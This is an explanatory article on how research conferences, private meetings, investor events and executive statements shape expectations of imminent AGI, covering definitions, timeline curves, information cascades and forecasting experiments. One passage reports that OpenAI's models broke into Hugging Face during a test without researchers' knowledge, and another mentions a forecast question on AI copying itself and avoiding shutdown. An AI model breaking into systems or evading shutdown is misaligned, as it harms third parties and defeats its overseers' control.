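# How conferences, investor events and executive statements shape expectations of imminent AGI

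## What are AGI, a timeline and an industry mood?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and investors, governments and researchers make plans that depend on when, or whether, those companies succeed. People base their expectations partly on published evidence, such as test results and trends in computing power, and partly on what others say at research conferences, private meetings, investor events and government summits. Many of the speakers there have a financial or reputational stake in when, or whether, AGI arrives.

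Much of the confusion about expectations of imminent AGI starts with vocabulary. AGI has several competing definitions. A "timeline" is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, but the term can refer to several quantities. An industry's "mood" usually includes no date or probability, though people often report it as if it were a forecast.

### Definitions of AGI

The best-known corporate definition comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, that this wording leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked it. OpenAI now relies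 on the term less. In April 2026 its chief executive published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as a turn from future AGI towards present questions of power.

Survey researchers needed a more precise definition, so AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to judge whether this was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. The survey also included a question on "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

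The two questions look nearly identical, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. But respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and FAOL an even chance only by 2116. In the newest round, answered in December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. In the FAOL block, respondents first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through concrete jobs may lead them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work for one question but not the other.

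The meaning of HLMI also varies between surveys. Müller and Bostrom's earlier *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) used it for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower bar than every task. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach this older wording to the newer survey's results. Readers comparing dates across surveys have to check which definition applies.

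*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a more recent definition. The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This definition demands high-quality work, but it is looser than HLMI because it leaves out manual work and lets the machine cost more than the person, so the definitions can't be ranked on a single scale from easy to hard.

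Forecasting sites have the same difficulty. Metaculus, where members of the public post probabilities, includes robotics in its AGI question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the question's definition is both too strict and too loose. AI could do most remote office work and still not meet it because robotics lags, while a system could meet it without being able to complete long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

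The least demanding definition of AGI in circulation came from a March 2026 podcast, when Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how long it would be until an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He pointed out that the company would not have to last: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He suggested that an AI agent might build an app that a few billion people use briefly for 50 cents before the business folds, but put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fridman had proposed the definition, which Fortune (2026) called very unusual, but R&D World later described it as Huang's own working definition.

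R&D World set Huang's answer beside one from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who expected AGI "within the next couple years". He meant a system that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 under the institute's definition. A newspaper reader that spring could therefore learn that AGI was already here, about two years off, or a quarter of a century away, even if all three sources agreed on what existing systems could do.

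AGI forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy. Electrification took two to four decades to measurably raise productivity in American factories. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

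Researchers disagree about whether and when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. In the first days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers one definition: a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. The Romanian outlet Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the range of answers.

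*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to replace argument about AGI with measurement. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition taken from psychological testing, and gives each system a percentage score. By Sarma and colleagues' account, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. The signatories include people who disagree about when AGI will arrive but evidently agree on a test for it, among them Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

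### Capabilities in late 2026

The evidence for fast progress is strong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for a software task that the model can complete at a given success rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI developers also report that their models now help build the next ones. Sarma and colleagues quote OpenAI describing GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". In September OpenAI released a model called Astra, and Brockman hinted that it might begin the age of AGI, according to a Bloomberg piece that Insider.gr (2026) published in Greek.

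Gains on ordinary office work look steadier. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and they found little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend holds, they expect 88% to 97% success on most such tasks by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality well short of a 90th-percentile professional's work.

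There are reasons for caution besides the pace of office work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities in February as "jagged", since leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long workflows. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, the last if AI begins to speed up AI research itself. That feedback loop matters most to short timelines, but outsiders have to infer it from indirect signals. Sarma and colleagues therefore want the laboratories to build standard measures of how much of their research AI performs. Researchers also disagree about self-improvement. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% thought that AI systems could already improve themselves with little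 human help, while 52.4% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

### Timelines as probability distributions

A careful timeline is a curve showing, for each future year, the probability that AGI will exist by then. The curve never falls, but it may level off below 100% because AGI may never arrive. People usually quote a single number from it, though not always the same one. The 10% year is when the curve first reaches 10%, the median is when it reaches 50%, and the most likely year is when it climbs fastest.

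An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 describes her beliefs with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with shape 2 and scale 10 years. Her 10% year is 2031, her most likely year is 2036 and her median is about 2043. She leaves a 10% chance that AGI comes after 2065. A journalist could report 2031, 2036 or 2043 as her forecast without getting a number wrong. The most likely year is the weakest claim of the three, because she gives AGI less than a 4% chance of arriving in 2036. For someone deciding how early to prepare, the 10% year probably matters most.

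Grace and colleagues built their survey around such curves. They asked half the respondents for the years at which they would give 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for probabilities at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the same survey can support a headline about next year or the middle of the century. The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. People who were given probabilities and asked for years reached 50% after 17 years, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities reached it after 34. The researchers did not know which form was more accurate and weighted them equally. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both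 the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

People who repeat a forecast also tend to leave out its conditions, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date. Its experts gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this combines medians from separate questions. The date with a 50% chance overall would then be after 2050. The forecast is also for when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives.

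### Moods and forecasts

A mood is a group's shared, informal sense of what is near and what is far. One example is Brockman's remark, in the same interview, that he would say he is "basically 70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI. The figure describes progress on a scale he did not name, not a probability. A clause in OpenAI's charter is much closer to a forecast because it gives both a probability and a deadline. The company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that gets near AGI first, and gives as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

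A forecast that has a deadline and a probability can be scored. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.64 and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04. Over many questions, the scores show whose probabilities are reliable. The institute's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon METR would record by the end of 2026, which anyone can check in January 2027. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from, so even someone who gives a precise AGI date has shown forecasting skill only on other questions.

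Moods can also turn quickly. According to the Bloomberg piece, people who expect catastrophe from AI had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years. Then, in late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Other developers made similar disclosures, and within two months those fears had entered public conversation. Numerical forecasts had moved more slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute's experts raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. That survey closed before the summer's incidents, so it doesn't capture the panel's reaction to them.

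People act on moods anyway. Huang told Fridman that early predictions of the end of radiology had scared people away from the profession, and that the world is now short of radiologists even though computers read scans superbly. This is an executive's anecdote in defence of his industry, but the mechanism he describes is simple, since students choose a speciality without waiting for a calibrated probability. Marcus made a similar complaint about investment in a keynote at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, calling the premise that AGI is close "a trillion dollar bet".

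### Three kinds of gathering

Peer-reviewed research conferences are the most open places where such moods form. The main ones in AI include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where reviewers select papers and their authors present them to academics, students and company researchers. Registration fees and corporate sponsors typically cover the costs. Much of what outsiders know about expert opinion also comes from these meetings, because AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at one of five such conferences or in one journal. But Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies are publishing less in these venues.

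The organiser of an invitation-only meeting chooses who attends. Guests tend to be a mix of laboratory staff, safety researchers, officials, funders and forecasters. The host institution, a philanthropic donor or a company usually pays. Participants can speak more freely than on a public stage, but outsiders often learn what they said only second-hand. Policy wargames are a similar kind of event. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

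Executive, investor and state events have the largest audiences. Companies pay for their own product launches, investor days and earnings calls, and shareholders, analysts, customers and journalists follow them. Long interviews like Huang's reach much the same audience. Speakers generally know more than their listeners about unreleased systems and gain from impressing them. Host governments pay much of the cost of state summits, which bring together ministers, executives and selected researchers. The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and India. Governments at the first summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

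## How can a gathering change what people believe?

A conference or private meeting can change what people seem to believe about AGI in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to learn anything about AI. The simplest is through who attends, because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to go to a meeting about it.

### Selection

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200, or 20%, expect AGI within five years. Half of those 200 attend a meeting on the subject, but only 5% of the other 800 do. The room then contains 100 people who expect AGI within five years and 40 who don't, so 71% of attendees hold this view although nobody has changed their mind. Only 100 of the 860 researchers who stayed away, about 12%, hold it, so someone who judges by them will think the view is rarer than it is.

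How far a conference misrepresents opinion in its field depends on how much more likely researchers with short AGI timelines are to attend than other researchers. If the odds that a researcher in the field has a short timeline are 1 to 4, and those researchers are ten times as likely to attend, the odds in the room are 10 to 4. An attendee could correct for this by dividing the odds by ten, but only if she knew the attendance rates, which usually nobody has measured. Even if short-timeline researchers were only twice as likely to attend, they would make up a third of the room, compared with a fifth of the field. The Curve, a conference in Berkeley on the future of AI, presumably selects for interest in AGI more strongly than NeurIPS does.

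A talk at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have drawn this kind of audience. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous poll of the audience. Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at between 40% and 60%. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. The Harvard attendees were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced since 2023, but these differences probably don't explain a tenfold gap.

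### Information cascades

The order in which people speak can also mislead a group, even one that represents its field perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this can happen among people who reason well. In an information cascade, a person who has seen what others chose does best to choose the same, whatever her own information suggests.

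Suppose researchers take turns saying whether AGI will come "soon" or "late". At first, everyone considers the two equally likely. Each speaker also has some private evidence, perhaps from her own experiments, that points to the right answer two times in three. The audience hears her conclusion but not her evidence.

The first speaker says whatever her evidence suggests. The second also follows his own evidence, because it either agrees with hers or cancels it out, and in a tie he goes with his own. Listeners can therefore infer what evidence each of them had. Suppose both say "soon", and the third speaker's evidence points to "late". All three pieces of evidence are equally reliable, so hers cancels one of the other two. That leaves a two-in-three chance that "soon" is right, so she rationally says "soon". She would have said it whatever her evidence, so the fourth speaker learns nothing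 from her and faces the same choice she did. He and everyone after him therefore say "soon" as well.

If the truth is "late", each of the first two speakers has misleading evidence with probability 1/3, so the chance that both do, and start a false cascade, is 1/9. If the first two disagree, their statements cancel out and the third speaker starts afresh, so a later pair can still mislead the group. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the overall chance that the group settles on the right answer as p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability that each person's evidence is right. If p is 2/3, the group settles on the right answer 80% of the time. On average, fewer than four people speak from their own evidence before the cascade begins. If 51 people pooled their evidence instead, most of it would point the right way more than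 99% of the time.

The number of experts who agree is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence they have. After two people have said "soon", a careful listener should put the probability that they are right at 80%, and it should stay at 80% after fifty more agree. A journalist who reports that 52 experts agree is then reporting the evidence of only two. If the first two speakers have evidence for "soon" and the next two have evidence for "late", the whole group says "soon", and reversing the order produces the opposite consensus. In this model, choosing the opening speakers influences the consensus more than choosing the rest.

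Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. Suppose that, after the two opening statements, someone publishes a contrary result that is no more reliable than one speaker's private evidence. A speaker whose own evidence points to "late" would then consider both answers equally likely and say so. This may be one reason moods about AI can turn quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that when the truth can change, behaviour may change much more often than the truth does. Social pressure, by contrast, tends to keep a mood stable, because people conform to fit in.

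The model depends heavily on speakers having only two answers. If they gave probabilities, the third speaker would say 67% when her evidence pointed to "late" and 89% when it pointed to "soon", and everyone could tell which evidence she had. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that finely graded answers usually prevent cascades for this reason. Cascades can return if people round their answers or if the scale is too narrow. When the most extreme answer available is "within a few years", people with quite different beliefs will all choose it. Moods are therefore more vulnerable to cascades than timelines with probabilities.

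Unlike in the model, some guests at a real meeting may have evidence so strong that they would contradict any number of earlier speakers. If such evidence can be arbitrarily strong in either direction, the group eventually learns the truth. But everyone in the model reports honestly, while a real chief executive may have shares to sell and therefore a reason to mislead. Listeners who don't notice that later speakers are repeating earlier ones will also be far too confident, because they count each repetition as new evidence.

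### Private information

Meetings can also make people's beliefs more accurate. If speakers shared their evidence as well as their conclusions, the group would get closer to the truth as more people spoke. People do share some evidence this way. Staff at a frontier laboratory may know how an unreleased model performed, which training methods failed and how much of their own work they now give to AI. They often can't publish any of this, but they may tell colleagues over dinner or at a meeting whose rules forbid attributing remarks to speakers.

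Such information can be very valuable. When METR added the Mythos preview to its results in May 2026, its longest published time horizon roughly doubled. Someone who had learned of this at a private meeting in April would have had good reason to expect AGI sooner, and so would the colleagues she told. An outsider might have thought they were all just adopting a fashionable view.

A listener can roughly distinguish evidence from other people's conclusions by asking what exactly she has heard. If an employee tells her "Our new model finishes three-hour tasks," she has evidence and can ask how the company tested it. "People inside think it's two years away" is a conclusion that may come from a cascade inside the company. Private evidence can also mislead her, because employees may talk about successes more readily than failures, and she may mistake one result heard from three guests for three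 results.

### Common knowledge and shared agendas

Gatherings are unusually good at changing what people believe their colleagues think about AGI. The political scientist Michael Chwe explained why in *Rational Ritual* (2001). A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A lecture can create common knowledge because everyone in the hall can see everyone else listening. Sending the same message privately to each person wouldn't, because the recipients wouldn't know who else had read it.

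Chwe argued that this matters most when people want to act only if others will. One of his examples was television advertising. Companies selling products that people buy partly because others do tended to pay more per viewer for slots in the most popular programmes, where viewers could assume that many others were watching.

Suppose that most members of a university department privately give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032, but each thinks the others find the idea silly, so nobody proposes a course on it or applies for a grant. Then a visiting speaker asks who takes the possibility seriously, and 60 of the 100 people in the room raise their hands. They can now plan openly around the possibility, though they have learned nothing new about AI and their private estimates may well stay at 30%. An outsider would see a sudden change of mood. If the speaker instead jokes about AGI and the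 room laughs, people can become less willing to plan for it openly.

A show of hands can also spread an error. In the room where selection had raised the share of people expecting AGI soon to 71%, everyone would see the same hands go up, and they might all wrongly conclude that most of the field expects it too.

Gatherings also influence what people work on afterwards. In 2008, organisation researchers Joseph Lampel and Alan Meyer wrote about "field-configuring events", such as conferences, trade shows and award ceremonies that help form a profession, technology or industry. People from many organisations meet briefly, in formal sessions and in the corridors, and leave with contacts, a shared vocabulary and a clearer idea of who matters. The Bletchley Park summit fits this description fairly well, since governments there commissioned a scientific report that officials and researchers still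 use as a common reference.

A gathering can influence beliefs about AGI without anyone arguing about dates. If every session is about how to prepare for AGI and none asks whether it is coming, attendees may start to treat its arrival as a working assumption. It is hard to know how often this happens, because scholars can easily recognise an influential meeting in hindsight but rarely study the many conferences that changed nothing.

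### Promises that become requirements

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a future technology affect what people do now. Harro van Lente, a founder of the field, described in 1993 how a promise can turn into a requirement. Someone makes a promise about a technology to attract money or attention. If enough people accept it, funders and companies put it on their agendas. Engineers then have to deliver it, and rival companies have to match it or explain why they aren't trying.

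Moore's law is a well-known example of a forecast that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade. Chipmakers later built a slower version of the trend into shared industry plans. Engineers had to keep to that schedule because a company that fell behind could expect to lose customers.

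The same could happen with AGI. If one chief executive tells investors to expect it by 2028, investors may ask rival companies for their dates. The rivals then set internal targets and hire people to meet them. By that point, an employee who voices doubt about the date at a conference is also questioning a plan her colleagues depend on.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies this research to two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the other by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett summarises a 2006 argument by Mads Borup and colleagues that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. He finds that both executives say they are not prophets but then make prophecies, and that both present AGI as the next step in history. They also acknowledge risks within an optimistic story and imply that companies like theirs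 are indispensable. He uses the term "vanguard vision" for a future described by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to decide which futures are possible.

Barkett accepts that the essays may also be ordinary signals to investors and regulators, but he considers that explanation incomplete. His study is evidence about what two executives wrote. He doesn't measure whether readers believed either essay, so their effect on audiences remains a conjecture.

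Vague promises may last longest. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises of transformation set so far in an undefined future that almost nobody can check them now. He contrasts broad technologies, whose backers can change the promise after a disappointment, with insulin, whose narrow purpose makes failure harder to recover from. AGI has enough competing definitions to give its promoters plenty of room to change their promises. But when someone gives a definition and a date, as Greg Brockman roughly did, others can eventually check the forecast.

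Promises of AGI are harder to dismiss as hype if they help bring it about. If talk of AGI attracts money and talented people, and these speed up research, then a forecaster should count the talk among the reasons to expect AGI sooner. Whether expectations affect investment that much is an empirical question, and money can't guarantee a scientific breakthrough.

### The certainty trough

While studying nuclear missile guidance systems for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that people's certainty about a technology depends on how close they are to the work. The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy were well aware of its weaknesses. Those who were committed to the missile programme but only used that knowledge were the most certain. People further away, who distrusted the programme or favoured a different technology, were very uncertain.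 MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

Some groups in AI fit this pattern. Many investors, suppliers and corporate customers depend on the frontier laboratories' success but learn about their research second-hand. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the laboratories their chips, has said that AGI is already here, though by a definition that is unusually easy to meet. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that the leading approach to AI is inadequate, is an example of a distant sceptic. Academic researchers who build AI systems and see them fail may be among the doubters close to the work.

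The frontier laboratories don't fit this pattern well. Their staff produce the knowledge about the most capable models, so they should be among the most doubtful, yet researchers there have often said in public that AGI could be close. Brockman could count as a committed manager rather than a builder, but that doesn't explain the researchers' views. They may have seen encouraging results that outsiders haven't. They may also own shares, or have joined because they already believed in AGI, which would be another case of selection. Surveys are needed to measure how far the groups' forecasts differ.

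MacKenzie's idea is also about how certain people are rather than which dates they predict. A researcher could have a median estimate of 2030 and still be very unsure, giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a good chance of taking until 2060. A proper test of the certainty trough would compare how widely each person's estimates are spread as well as their medians.

### Experiments on discussion

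The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments on whether long discussion changes informed people's minds. Participants discussed the risk of catastrophe more than the date of AGI, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether discussion changes beliefs about timelines.

The larger experiment was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, with superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects relevant to human survival. Participants estimated the probability of various disasters, wrote down their reasons and refined their forecasts in teams. They could earn money for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The median specialist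 put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do, but easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. People who spend much of their time in self-selected groups might easily make that mistake, although the tournament didn't test this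 explanation.

The format may have contributed too. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics. Another recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Perhaps the participants were less stubborn than the result suggests and had little discussion.

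The second experiment was more intensive but had a small sample. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

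The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median forecasts, before and after the collaboration, of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11 people) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical (11 people) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the concerned group's median forecast and the sceptics' shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. Its median fell from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. The discussion may have caused little of even this small change, since many participants didn't attribute their shifts to arguments they had heard. There was also no comparison group, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks earlier, so some people might have changed their forecasts anyway.

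Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the matter, such as whether independent investigators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions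 to close only about 5% of the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so neither group's record gave the other a clear reason to defer. Both had underestimated progress in AI, so if they had converged on AI in 2022, they might have agreed on a forecast that was too low.

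Experts in other fields seem only somewhat more willing to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had collaborated with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many developed a more detailed view of where it applied. These results are self-reported, and people who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open-minded than most.

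Newcomers are easier to persuade, at least in the short term. After the Harvard event, 29 of the 89 people who answered both polls gave a higher range for the risk and six gave a lower one. The average rose by only about six percentage points, though the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People also became more confident in their answers, especially newcomers.

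Kestin and Soares had an interest in the result, since Soares was the speaker. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing him, although the poll was anonymous. They polled people immediately afterwards, so the shift may have faded within days. The pattern also has more than one possible explanation, because newcomers had the most to learn from the arguments and were also the least able to judge them.

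These results count against a simple version of the cascade account. In the worked example, one speaker's conclusion doubles a listener's odds that AGI will come soon. In the 2023 experiment, eight weeks of discussion raised the median sceptic's odds of catastrophe by about 20% and lowered the median concerned participant's by 25%. If experts with settled views give their opponents' conclusions so little weight, a few confident talks probably won't make them abandon their own evidence. A conference may sound more optimistic than the previous year's only because different people attended.

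But these experiments were unlikely to produce a cascade. Participants gave exact probabilities and explained them, and cascades are least likely under those conditions. The 2023 project also chose people because they disagreed, whereas a cascade usually needs listeners who are undecided and trust the speakers. Students, investors and officials new to AI may fit that description much better than the experts in these studies.

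Changes of mind could also spread within each camp. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, for both camps, one of the more informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Someone who ignores her opponents for eight weeks might still reconsider if several colleagues she respects did so first.

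## How has the mood at AI research meetings changed since 2024?

Hardly anyone has asked attendees at an AI research meeting the same question two years in a row, so most of what outsiders know about the mood there since 2024 comes from individual attendees' accounts. There are also a few counts, including one of poster titles and one very short poll.

### NeurIPS 2024

Ilya Sutskever gave the most widely discussed talk at NeurIPS in Vancouver in December 2024. He had co-founded OpenAI, left it that May and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. NeurIPS was honouring a machine translation paper he had co-written ten years earlier, and in the talk he predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end".

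In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. For years, companies had improved their models mainly by adding text and computing power. Sutskever argued that computing power would keep growing but text wouldn't, because there is only one internet. He suggested the field might turn to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), training text written by AI, or models that compute for longer before answering. OpenAI had released an early version of one such model, o1, in September.

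Sutskever said in the talk that the field was obviously heading for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he gave no date. The talk could still easily be heard as a warning that progress was about to slow. A week later, OpenAI announced o3, which used the same approach as o1 and scored much higher on hard mathematics and programming tests.

Many people at NeurIPS may not have been thinking about AGI at all. Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, had told friends that half of the attendees wouldn't know what it was. To settle the argument, Gao (2026) recalls in *My hobby*, he walked around the conference hall asking people whether they knew what the letters stood for, and asked those who said yes to tell him. Of the 38 people he counted, 24 (63%) got it right. One person guessed "Amazon general intelligence", but most of the others just said no.

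Other researchers doubted the result when Gao posted it online. One argued that nearly everyone in the field must have heard of AGI, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had talked about it for years, and that people who considered it hype might have brushed him off. Others wondered whether Chinese or Indian researchers used a different term. Gao replied that he had asked what the letters stood for, not what AGI meant, and that the people who said no had seemed confused rather than dismissive. He thought researchers everywhere learned technical terms in English, but he hadn't recorded anyone's first language. He had also left out two people who said they knew and then walked away. Including them would put the result between 60% and 65%.

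The small sample is a bigger problem. Even if Gao had picked his 38 people at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 77%. He instead asked whoever was passing and willing to talk, which at NeurIPS can include recruiters and exhibitors. The question also doesn't measure timelines, since someone can know what AGI stands for and not expect it until 2100.

### The doubts of late 2025

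Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman said that using it would be like having "a legitimate Ph.D.-level expert in anything" on hand. In September, The Atlantic (2025) called the model a major step up in a few areas, including coding, but "at best, a modest improvement" by most rigorous measures. OpenAI had spent nearly three years and billions of dollars on it, so a modest gain cast doubt on the whole approach. According to the article, most people in the industry still thought companies would eventually find another way to speed up progress.

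About two months after the release, some 350 people met at Lighthaven in Berkeley for The Curve, a conference run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, and few of them seem to have concluded that AI was stalling. Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* collects accounts from attendees, including Anthropic's head of policy, a policy director at Meta, the president of the American Federation of Teachers and an editor at *War Room*, a right-wing show. *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), by someone who helped run the event, describes policy specialists as much better informed about AI than the writer had expected, though some still had moments of alarm.

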